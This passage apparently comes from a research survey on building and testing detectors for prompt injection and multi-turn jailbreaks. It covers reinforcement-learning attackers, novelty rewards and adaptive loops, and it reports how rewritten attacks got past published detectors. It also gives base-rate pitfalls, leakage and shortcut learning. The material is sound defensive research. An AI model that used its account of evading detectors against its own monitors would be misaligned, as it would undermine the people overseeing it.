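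4. Add matched harmless conversations, such as chats in which birdwatchers ask the same assistant about herons for their own reasons.
5. Remove near-duplicates, such as fifty attacks that differ only in the name of a bird.
6. Train the detector.
7. Attack again. The developer retrains the attacker with the new detector in place, adds the conversations that get past it to the training data, and repeats the process.

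For agents, verification also checks whether the agent completed the user's task, as in AgentDojo. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and an agent together. To collect examples of good behaviour under attack, they began with 7,859 runs in which the agent had resisted the attack and completed the user's task. They rejected 885 for other faults, such as tool errors, and then kept only one run per starting situation, which left 4,907.

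Near-duplicates also distort testing. If an attack is in the training data and a slightly reworded copy is in the test data, the detector can catch the copy just because it memorized the original. Conversations that branch from the same opening should therefore all go into the same set.

The last step is necessary because testing on old attacks shows only whether the defender has learned to stop them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains the target model rather than a detector, and describes a separate reinforcement-learning attacker for each version of the target, defended and undefended. OpenAI's hardening loop for Atlas also repeats the attack after each update.

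### Is a failed attack still an attack?

The right label depends on what the detector is for. One detector might flag attempts to get the code word, while another might predict whether the assistant will reveal it. They need different labels for the same conversations:

| Conversation | Word revealed? | Label for flagging attempts | Label for predicting leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker narrows down the bird and gets the word | Yes | Attack | Leak |
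| An attacker tries ten approaches and gets nothing | No | Attack | No leak |
| The attacker model drifts into a chat about binoculars | No | Leave out | No leak |
| A birdwatcher asks where herons nest | No | Harmless | No leak |
| A birdwatcher asks for a bird fact, and the assistant blurts out the code word | Yes | Harmless | Leak |

A failed attack is still a positive example for a detector that flags attempts. Labels for predicting leaks become outdated when the assistant changes. If its developer trains it to keep the secret better, some conversations labelled "leak" would no longer end in one, even with the same attacker messages.

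Keeping only successful attacks makes more sense for training an agent than a detector, because an agent has little to correct in a run where it already behaved well. A detector trained this way can learn a shortcut. If every attack in the training data ends with the assistant saying "heron" and no harmless conversation does, the detector can get a perfect score by looking for that word, which appears too late to stop the attack.

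*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on runs without an attack, runs in which it resisted an attack, and corrected versions of runs in which it was fooled. In the corrected versions, the agent declines to pursue the attacker's goal and continues with the user's task.

The binoculars case shows why the attacker's instructions are an unreliable label. The attacker model was told to get the code word, but it never tries to in the conversation. A detector can learn nothing useful from that example except how the attacker model writes. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem when generating attacks to train a detector for web pages. A second model discards any attack that no longer pursues its goal, doesn't fit the page, or isn't a prompt injection.

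### Which turn carries the label?

A detector that can raise an alarm on any turn needs a label for each partial conversation. The attack label should start at the first turn with real evidence of an attack, although people may disagree about which turn that is in a gradual conversation. Copying the final label back to every turn is the easiest method, but it marks an attacker's opening "hello" as an attack. Labelling only the turn on which the word leaks would teach the detector to react too late.

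Indirect injection is easier to label because the simulator knows which tool result contains the planted text. Yang and colleagues also record when the agent first departs from the user's task to serve the attacker. If the agent reads a planted file on turn 2 and starts writing an email for the attacker on turn 5, a detector that looks for planted text should learn from turn 2, and one that monitors the agent's behaviour should learn from turn 5. CoDeL gives extra weight in training to successful attacks in which the agent departs from the task long after reading the planted text.

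Some openings are common to attackers and harmless users. Suppose 100 training conversations begin with the same question about water birds, and 20 of them turn out to be attacks. Copying the final labels back gives the detector 20 positive and 80 negative examples of identical text. This isn't a mistake. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for a predicted probability p, the average error on this opening is

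−0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.2. The detector learns that the opening is weak evidence and waits for more. But if the developer forgot to include harmless conversations with this opening, all the examples are positive, and the detector learns to flag anyone who asks about water birds.

The estimate also depends on the mix of conversations in the training data. Cao and colleagues' main training set is almost balanced, with 86,783 malicious samples and 90,802 harmless ones. Suppose an opening is twice as common in attacks as in harmless conversations. A detector trained on balanced data will estimate a 67% chance that a conversation with that opening is an attack. If only one real conversation in a thousand is an attack, the correct figure is 2 ÷ (2 + 999), or about 0.2%. The developer has to correct the scores for this difference or choose the alarm threshold using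 realistic traffic.

### Learning the attacker's style

A detector learns whatever distinguishes attacks from harmless conversations in its training data, which may have nothing to do with attacking. If the attacker model writes long, tidy messages and the harmless conversations come from people who make typos, the detector can succeed by recognizing tidy writing. It would then miss a human attacker who makes typos and flag a harmless user who writes carefully. The detector can also rely on the length of the conversation or the position of the planted text, if these differ between attacks and harmless conversations.

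Matched harmless examples remove some of these clues. For each web page, Cao and colleagues had the same model write one insertion with an attack goal and one without, and put both in the same kind of place, such as a pop-up or a comment. A detector therefore couldn't tell the two apart by page, position or author. The harmless insertions might still differ from what people write, so a developer would also need some real web pages or conversations.

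Training a detector on opening messages alone is one way to look for such artefacts in the code-word case. The first message of a gradual attack should reveal almost nothing, so a high score would mean the detector was detecting the attacker model's style.

Test attacks from the same attacker would have the same style and hide the problem. They should come from a different attacker, preferably one based on another model or a person. Yang and colleagues did something close to this by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. They kept each attack's goal, position and target tool but made the harmful request look like part of the normal work, with several reasonable tool calls before the agent went wrong. These are the numbers of attacks that succeeded against three existing defences:

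| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| TSGuard, a separate detector | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| PIGuard, a separate detector | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |

The detectors apparently relied on features of the original attacks that an attacker doesn't need. But the researchers designed the new versions to be harder to notice, so the increase doesn't come only from a change of style.

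### When more attacks give a weaker defence

An attacker that keeps reusing one trick can fill a training set with thousands of versions of it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better defence. It ran two reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user task and attack goal from AgentDyn, and kept every injection that worked. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

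The researchers then trained the agent on each collection and attacked it on 40 pairs from AgentDojo. They used three methods that the agent hadn't trained against: a fixed set of attacks called ChatInject, the tree search TAP, and an evolutionary search. The two searches had about 250 attempts per pair. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked. The last column is for attacks collected with He and colleagues' own program, PIPETTE:

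| Agent and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups, but only the first gap is large. The other gaps are only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those rows are weak evidence on whether a bigger collection helps. The researchers made the 40-pair test hard by choosing pairs on which simple attacks had already fooled an undefended Qwen3-4B.

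Supervised training may look safest in the table partly because it made Llama give up more often, and an agent that gives up is harder to hijack. Llama completed 40.2% of harmless tasks originally, but only about 16% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's collection was weak because it repeated a few techniques. Other research cited in *AutoPI* (2026) supports this. In one experiment, researchers added reinforcement-learning attacks to a model's training data, but the attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In jailbreak research, training on a wider range of techniques improved resistance to new attacks even though the amount of training data stayed the same. This tests variety more cleanly than PIPETTE's comparison, where the size of the collections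 also changed.

### PIPETTE's reward for new techniques

RL-Hammer's attacker earned its rewards for variety through superficial changes. PIPETTE instead compares descriptions of how the attacks work:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. The program turns the descriptions into vectors and finds a small set of basic techniques that it can combine to reconstruct them. This set is the dictionary.
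3. For each new attack, another language model judges how fully the techniques in the dictionary explain it. The result is a score from 0 to 1.
4. The attacker gets a bonus for whatever the dictionary doesn't explain, but only if the attack works.

The bonus is

success × (1 − explained score)

where success is 1 or 0. If an attacker gets the code word by a familiar method with an explained score of 1, the bonus is zero. A successful attack with a score of 0.25 gets a bonus of 0.75. If it had failed, it would get nothing, so the attacker can't collect the bonus by writing strange text that doesn't work.

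The program regularly rebuilds the dictionary, adding new techniques and keeping the old ones. A technique therefore stops earning the bonus after the attacker has used it for a while, and returning to it later doesn't restore the bonus. Familiar attacks still earn the ordinary reward when they succeed.

With this reward, the attacker produced 8,299 successful injections against Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three collections. Agents trained on these injections were the hardest to hijack in all four setups, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The new techniques probably helped, but the attackers also sampled their attacks differently, and He and colleagues haven't compared the language model's technique scores with human judgments. They don't claim that lack of variety is the only reason for PISmith's poor results.

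The complete PIPETTE program also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether the planned tool calls serve the user's task. Under the evolutionary search, the number of tasks on which GPT-OSS-20B was hijacked fell from 37 of 40 to 4 of 40, and the model still completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

PIPETTE trains an agent, and nobody has shown that its reward would help a detector. It seems likely to, since a detector can also learn the wording of one repeated trick. But ten new techniques from the same attacker model may still share that model's style, which is an additional problem for a detector that the reward doesn't address.

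### Training the attacker and the defender in alternation

He and colleagues trained the attacker only against the original agent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also collects attacks against a frozen model before training the defender. This is simpler than repeated rounds, but the attacker never gets to look for weaknesses in the improved defender. CoDeL, CoER and WARD do repeat the attack, though they differ in what they update:

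| Program | What changes in the attacker | What changes in the defender | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | The model's weights | The agent's weights, in a later stage | The original agent, while the attacker trains |
| CoDeL | The results stored in a search tree | A small set of weights added to the agent | The model that writes the attacks and the agent's original weights |
| CoER | The model's weights | The agent's weights, at the same time | Saved copies of earlier attackers and agents |
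| WARD | Notes on what worked and failed | A separate detector's weights | The attacker's weights |

CoDeL's attacker is a search program that builds a tree of possible injection points, methods and texts for each user task. A language model writes the candidates. The search favors branches that have worked, especially those where the agent took several turns to go wrong, but also tries branches it has rarely used. After each round, the agent trains on the new attacks, and the search continues against the updated agent. About a quarter of the training situations contain no attack, so that the agent doesn't forget how to do ordinary work.

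Yang and colleagues also ran the program with one side frozen:

| What changed | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacker and agent | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Agent only, against fixed attacks | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The agent learned to stop almost all of the fixed attacks within three rounds, after which further training on them helped little. The last row shows that the search finds better attacks when the agent is not updated. Without that result, the falling success rate in the first row could simply mean that the attacker was weak.

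Training against the changing attacks reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2%. Training on fixed attacks reduced it to 9.7%, which is most of the improvement. On two other test suites, whose attacks adapt to the defence, the success rates were 8.1% and 12.4%.

### CoER and attacks that adapt during a task

CoER is closer to multi-turn injection because its attacker can plant text in several tool results during one task and adjust later injections after seeing how the agent reacted. With at most three injections per task, seeing the agent's actions and its own earlier attempts raised the trained attacker's success rate against an untrained agent from 29.6% to 38.8%.

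Zhang and colleagues train the attacker and the agent in three stages. First, the attacker learns from every attacking turn in 3,995 successful attack conversations written by stronger models, including early attempts that may not have contributed to the success. Next, the attacker and agent train together with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent gets a positive reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attack. Finally, the trained attackers attack two stronger models, and the agent learns from the runs in which those models resisted the attack and finished the task.

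With the same trained attacker used against every version, joint training reduced attack success from 41.3% to 25.8%, and the last stage reduced it to 0.2%. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 54.8% and then to 76.2%. Most of the reduction therefore came from imitating stronger models, though joint training contributed to that stage as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the starting agent and the attacks in the examples it imitated:

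| Starting agent | Examples with fixed attacks | Examples with the trained attackers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After joint training | 9.0% | 0.25% |

These attack success rates come from single runs of the evaluation, with the same number of training examples in each case. Both parts helped, but a previously untrained agent that learned to imitate good responses to fixed attacks reached 15.0%, lower than the 25.8% from joint training alone.

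The results were weaker with a different attacker. On AgentLAB, a benchmark where GPT-5.4 writes adaptive attacks, 37.4% of attacks succeeded against the original agent, 15.8% against the jointly trained agent, and 14.1% against the final agent. The last stage made little difference against GPT-5.4, though it almost eliminated successes by CoER's own attacker. The tasks also differ, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. The last stage did help against some other outside attacks. For example, it reduced the success rate of a harder set of fixed attacks from InjecAgent from 17.4% to 2.0%.

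### Cycling and forgetting

Alternating training can cycle through the same attacks. Suppose the attacker first gets the code word through questions about the bird's habitat, and the detector learns to flag those. The attacker then switches to asking for one letter at a time. If the detector trains only on the new attacks, it may forget the habitat questions, and the attacker can go back to them. Each side keeps beating the other's latest version, but the detector never learns to stop both attacks.

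CoER reduces this risk by keeping older versions of the attacker and agent as opponents. Of the training runs that include an attack, 40% match the latest attacker with the latest agent, 50% match one of them with an older version of the other, and 10% use fixed attacks. Only the latest versions learn. Including older opponents lowered the attack success rate at the end of joint training by only about 2 points, from 28.1% without them. They may have helped the attacker more. In a single comparison, its success rate against the untrained agent was 65.7% with older opponents and 58.2% without them.

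To check whether the finished agent had forgotten what it learned, Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every task. At least one of the eight attempts worked on 5.0% of tasks, compared with 0.25% for a single attempt. The agent had therefore retained most of what it learned, but testing it once against the latest attacker would have missed many of its remaining weaknesses.

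Sparse reward can also make a retrained attacker fail. Zhang et al. froze the final agent and continued training the attacker against it, but its success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is good evidence that the agent resists that attacker, but not that it would resist one with more successes to learn from. He et al. mention the same difficulty as a possible obstacle to a second round of PIPETTE. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which trains models against jailbreaks that involve images, avoids it for the first few steps by letting the attacker practise on an undefended model.

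An attacker can also overlook a weakness it is able to exploit. According to *AutoPI*, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could choose its techniques freely, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. A defender may therefore still have such weaknesses even if a retrained general attacker fails against it.

### Putting a separate detector in the loop

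A brief search found no study that trains a separate detector on conversations from a reinforcement-learning attacker and then retrains the attacker against that detector, though one may exist. The closest is WARD, which has a separate detector and an attacker that responds to it, but the attacker is a prompted model with a memory, and each example is a single web page with the user's instruction.

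Cao and colleagues first trained the detector on their matched pages and on attacks aimed at it. They then alternated between attacks and training. The attacker had up to five attempts to get an injection past the detector, and it saw the detector's reasoning after each failure. It kept notes on what worked for each page and for the website as a whole. The detector then trained with GRPO on the attacks that got through. It received the full reward for giving the right verdict and identifying whether the injection was in the page's code, its visible image or both, and half the reward for the right verdict alone.

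The researchers used separate websites for the main training, the loop and the tests. After the last round, the same kind of attacker, now with ten attempts, got past the detector in 3.1% to 5.6% of cases. A different attack program with a different attacker model succeeded about 3% of the time on text tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents, compared with 46% to 92% against three existing defences. This second test is better evidence than the first, because the detector couldn't have passed it by recognizing the original attacker's style.

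The detector also raised few false alarms, wrongly flagging about 0.25% of the steps a GPT-4o agent took on harmless web tasks. At about 9.5 steps per task, roughly 2% of tasks would have a false alarm if the errors were independent.

WARD's attacker may be easier to stop than a trained one. Its notes help it reuse tricks, but its weights never change, so it can't learn from thousands of attempts as the attackers in RL-Hammer and CoER do. Each page is also either malicious or harmless by itself, so WARD doesn't deal with openings that could lead to either an attack or an ordinary conversation.

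## Why can a detector do well on a fixed test and badly in use?

A fixed test runs a detector on a set of attacks and harmless conversations that doesn't change in response to the detector. The result can mislead even if no attacker adapts, because attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in most tests, and real harmless conversations look more suspicious than those in tests. Test sets can also contain clues to the right answer that a detector won't have in use.

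### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Under 1% of its flags are correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged conversations to find one attack. Perfect recall would add only ten correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

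Indirect injection may be even rarer on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every injected page it caught. Attacks may be more common in other sources. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, which they describe as close to an estimate for résumés. At that rate, 48% of the detector's flags would be correct.

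Deployed systems therefore need very low false-alarm rates. Anthropic's jailbreak filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuses 0.05% of production traffic, a figure that includes any real attacks. A probe that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, so a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check.

In the example of a million conversations, suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first detector and makes independent mistakes. It would confirm 81 attacks and about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the final flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because if the first detector wrongly flags a crime novel, the second check may well do the same.

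### How F1 can reward flagging everything

F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test, so a detector that would be useless in practice can still score well. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents BAGEL, a detector that averages the scores of some or all of its nine small classifiers. Each classifier is a copy of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 fine-tuned on a different collection of single prompts.

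The researchers tested BAGEL on 2,400 conversations from three multi-turn datasets, two of them collections of jailbreaks, without training it on any conversations. In one version, it read the whole conversation as a single input. In the other, it scored each turn separately, as a "chunk", and flagged the conversation if any turn looked malicious. They also tested other detectors, including ToxicDetector, which uses a language model's internal representations:

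| Detector and input | F1 | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAGEL, five classifiers, whole conversation | 0.660 | 10.6% | 74.8% |
| BAGEL, five classifiers, chunks | 0.648 | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers, whole conversation | 0.704 | 15.5% | 50.8% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers, chunks | 0.664 | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| ToxicDetector, whole conversation | 0.647 | 48.6% | 6.7% |

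BAGEL's F1 of 0.704 was the highest of any detector, but it flagged half of the harmless conversations. The error rates imply that about 48% of the test conversations were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 0.65. The version with five classifiers, whose F1 of 0.660 appears in the paper's abstract, scored only slightly higher.

ToxicDetector has a higher balanced accuracy than BAGEL's best version, 0.72 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless conversations passed. In a million conversations containing 100 attacks, BAGEL's best version would flag about 508,000 harmless conversations and catch about 85 attacks. ToxicDetector would flag about 67,000 and catch 51. Hassan and colleagues chose BAGEL's thresholds to maximize F1. Stricter thresholds would reduce its false alarms, but the results don't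 show how many attacks it would then catch.

Scoring the whole conversation gave a higher F1 than scoring chunks, partly because each chunk is another chance for a false alarm. This result doesn't settle whether context helps, because BAGEL's classifiers can read at most 512 tokens (roughly 380 words) and the researchers truncated longer conversations. The test conversations in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* average about 1,962 tokens, nearly four times that limit. If the only revealing message is in the part that was cut, scoring chunks may catch it, but scoring the truncated conversation will not.

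### Synthetic and real harmless conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, which tested the jailbreak detector GradSafe, shows how much a result can depend on the harmless conversations. GradSafe pairs each prompt with a reply that begins by agreeing to help, then computes the model's gradient, which describes how each weight would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores each prompt by how closely its gradient matches the average for known harmful prompts.

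The researchers applied this score to windows of one or more consecutive user messages and gave each conversation its highest window score. They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. They compared these attacks with 183 harmless conversations generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then with 2,000 real chats from a collection called WildChat. These are the results with three-message windows and a threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations:

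| Harmless conversations | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |

The attacks and the detector were the same in both rows. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have expected the detector to work fairly well, but once deployed it would have flagged nearly everybody.

The synthetic users were too easy to tell from attackers. They chatted politely about topics like cooking, travel and hobbies, didn't change the subject, and usually stopped after two turns. A model asked to play a harmless user tends to play an uncontroversial one, but real people write violent fiction, get angry, and ask about malware because they work in security. In the code-word case, a simulated birdwatcher asks where herons nest, while a real one might also ask, out of curiosity, whether the assistant has secret instructions.

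The false alarms from Corll's phrase-matching detector came from role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and stories with authority figures. Corll kept only WildChat conversations in which every turn was marked as non-toxic, so the detector might raise more false alarms on unfiltered traffic.

Realism accounts for only part of the gap between 0.98 and 0.76. The WildChat conversations were matched to the attacks in length, but the synthetic ones were shorter, so they had fewer windows that could score high. Some WildChat users had also pasted in jailbreak templates, and flagging those conversations may not be a mistake. But such conversations would have to be very common to explain a false-positive rate of 90.9%.

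Longer windows made the detector worse. On WildChat, AUROC fell from 0.81 with single messages to 0.76 with three-message windows and 0.74 with the whole history. At a 10% false-positive rate, the detector caught 50.8% of attacks when it read single messages and 32.0% when it read the whole history. The researchers think that harmless messages dilute the strong signal from a few others. But when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, the whole history worked best, although its AUROC was only 0.59.

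In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a different detector did better when it read the user's earlier messages as well as the current one. It flagged 22.0% of harmless conversations instead of 51.2%, and missed 4.2% of attacks instead of 6.3%. The test was small, judging by the percentages, which fit 82 harmless conversations and 142 attacks. Still, more context evidently helps some detectors and harms others, so a developer has to test it for each detector and target.

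### Harmless tool outputs

Agents read a lot of text that doesn't resemble chat or ordinary documents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, executed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer-service simulator, with no attacks present, and ran fifteen published injection detectors on the outputs. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Since one flag can stop a task, ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks.

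Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a tool's message confirming a password change. Some detectors did not have this problem, and Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Detectors with many false alarms on one simulator tended to have many on the other, so a test on simulated tool outputs may be a reasonable guide to false alarms in a real agent, unlike a test on emails and web pages.

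### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage lets a detector pass a test using something it learned in training that wouldn't help it on new attacks. Suppose a developer generates ten conversations for each of 200 harmful goals, then splits the conversations at random into training and test sets. Most goals will appear in both sets, so the detector can learn which subjects come up in attacks without learning what an attack looks like. Shared templates and a shared attacker model cause the same problem. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve it, because two conversations can have the same goal without sharing a sentence.

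Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on single prompts, using 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, other attacks and harmless text. Fomin trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Recognizing the dataset would often be enough to classify a prompt correctly in the first test, because six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. Balancing the classes and several other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

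The format of the training data can matter more than the attacks in it. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

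The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Checking the training data for copies of the test attacks will therefore miss much of the problem. A multi-turn detector should be tested on goals, templates, attacker models and sources of harmless conversations that were not in its training data.

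### Length and position as clues

A detector can also do well on a test by relying on conversation length. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo jailbreak attempts and trained classifiers to predict which ones succeeded from how the conversation's meaning shifted between messages. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, mainly because failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average.

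Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' inputs made almost no difference. Another input, the total distance between successive messages, grows with every turn and so still reveals the length. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of the longer conversations, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Every conversation was an attack, so neither figure shows how well the method would distinguish attackers from harmless users. But a test that includes harmless users can have the same flaw if, say, simulated attackers always use ten turns and simulated harmless users leave after three. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing conversation lengths.

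In tests of indirect injection, a detector can use the position of the planted text as a clue. Tests on AgentDojo often compare the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text. It had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the text's wording. The AUROC fell to 0.65 to 0.75 when they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection.

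Ordinary probes on the agent's hidden states had learned similar shortcuts. At their default threshold, they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like the injections. Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data and switched to a slightly different classifier, which reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. Most of the improvement came from the added data. It couldn't have shown up on the usual test, where both kinds of probe had an AUROC of nearly 1.

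Those results are for applications the probes were trained on. In new applications, the improved probes still raised few false alarms, but they caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, while the ordinary probes caught 95%. The shortcuts also mattered less at a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs, the ordinary probes caught 87% of successful attacks and the improved ones caught 74%.

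### What a sound fixed test reports

The most useful single result is recall at a false-positive rate chosen in advance. For a multi-turn detector, this rate should be per conversation, since false alarms accumulate over turns. The threshold should come from separate data that resembles real traffic. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for testing, which, as Liu notes, favours the detectors. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds on a different kind of data from the test data. *Confidently Wrong*, a 2026 paper on detector calibration, describes a stricter evaluation that applies one threshold to every dataset, removes duplicates across datasets, and holds out one dataset at a time.

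Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless conversations. If a detector raises no false alarms in n conversations, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 conversations with no false alarms, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. In the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025), Anthropic tested its classifiers on 5,000 real conversations with its Claude models. The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

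An average over all attacks can hide a complete failure on one kind. With single-message windows, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.81 on the human-written jailbreaks but only 0.50, no better than chance, on 149 successful Crescendo attacks. With three-message windows, its AUROC on the Crescendo attacks fell to 0.31, meaning that they usually scored lower than harmless chats. The researchers hadn't designed these attacks to evade GradSafe. Crescendo's messages are calm and formal, and the harmful content appears mostly in the target's replies, which weren't part of the detector's input. A test should therefore give separate results for each family of attacks, and for short and long conversations.

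A test should also measure false positives separately on harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of single prompts, found that a detector could be nearly perfect on data like its training set and still block many legitimate questions about security. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes look for requests to help with hacking, include harmless multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks. The false-positive rate on these difficult cases will be higher than in ordinary traffic, so a test should report both rates.

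Finally, the test should record the turn on which the detector raises an alarm, because ordinary recall counts an alarm as a success even if it comes after the harm. A better measure is the share of attacks that the detector flags before the first harmful reply or action, at the chosen false-positive rate. BAGEL's whole-conversation test can't provide this, because it scored each conversation only after it ended.

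## How can a detector be tested against an attacker that adapts to it?

Once a detector is in use, an attacker can revise a failed attack and try again. In an adaptive test, attackers do this before the detector is deployed, and the detector is then evaluated by how it performs against the best attack anyone finds.

### Robust recall

Robust recall is the lowest recall that any attacker within a stated budget can force on a detector, at a fixed false-positive rate:

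robust recall(B, α) = minimum of recall(A, α) over all attackers A with budget B

Here α is the false-positive rate, and recall(A, α) is the share of attacker A's goals that the detector stops A from achieving. The detector fails on a goal if at least one of A's permitted tries both gets past it and achieves the goal. If getting past the detector were enough, an attacker could reduce recall to zero by sending harmless messages. The false-positive rate has to stay fixed because a detector could otherwise get perfect recall against every attacker by flagging everything.

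Developers can't calculate this minimum because they can't list every possible attacker. Each attacker they try gives only an upper bound. Suppose a detector guards the code-word assistant in 100 different scenarios. It stops a fixed collection of attacks in 95 of them, a search program in 60 and a group of people in 35. Its robust recall is then at most 35%. If a fourth attacker fails in every scenario, the bound stays at 35%, but a fifth might lower it to 10%.

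### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If a detector misses 2% of attacks and an attacker has 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that chance down to 10%, the detector could miss only about 0.1% of tries.

Real tries are rarely independent, though, and some goals are harder than others, so the formula can be far off. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model to write indirect injections. On AgentDojo, the model succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single tries. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 94% of the time, but the model's actual success rate within ten tries was 38%.

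The 3/n rule for false alarms also bounds an attacker's success rate when every attack fails. If 300 independent tries all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%. Even at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 tries. The rule also requires the tries to be independent. If a search program revises one text 300 times and gets stuck, the result is closer to one observation than to 300.

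Above all, the bound applies only to the attacker that made the tries. Yin and colleagues give an example using Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection. On one set of questions about long documents, an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO failed on all ten tries at each of what appear to be 100 cases. The calculation above would put that attacker's success rate below about 0.3%. PISmith, which started from the same model and trained on the same data, succeeded on 61% of single tries and on 99% of cases within ten tries.

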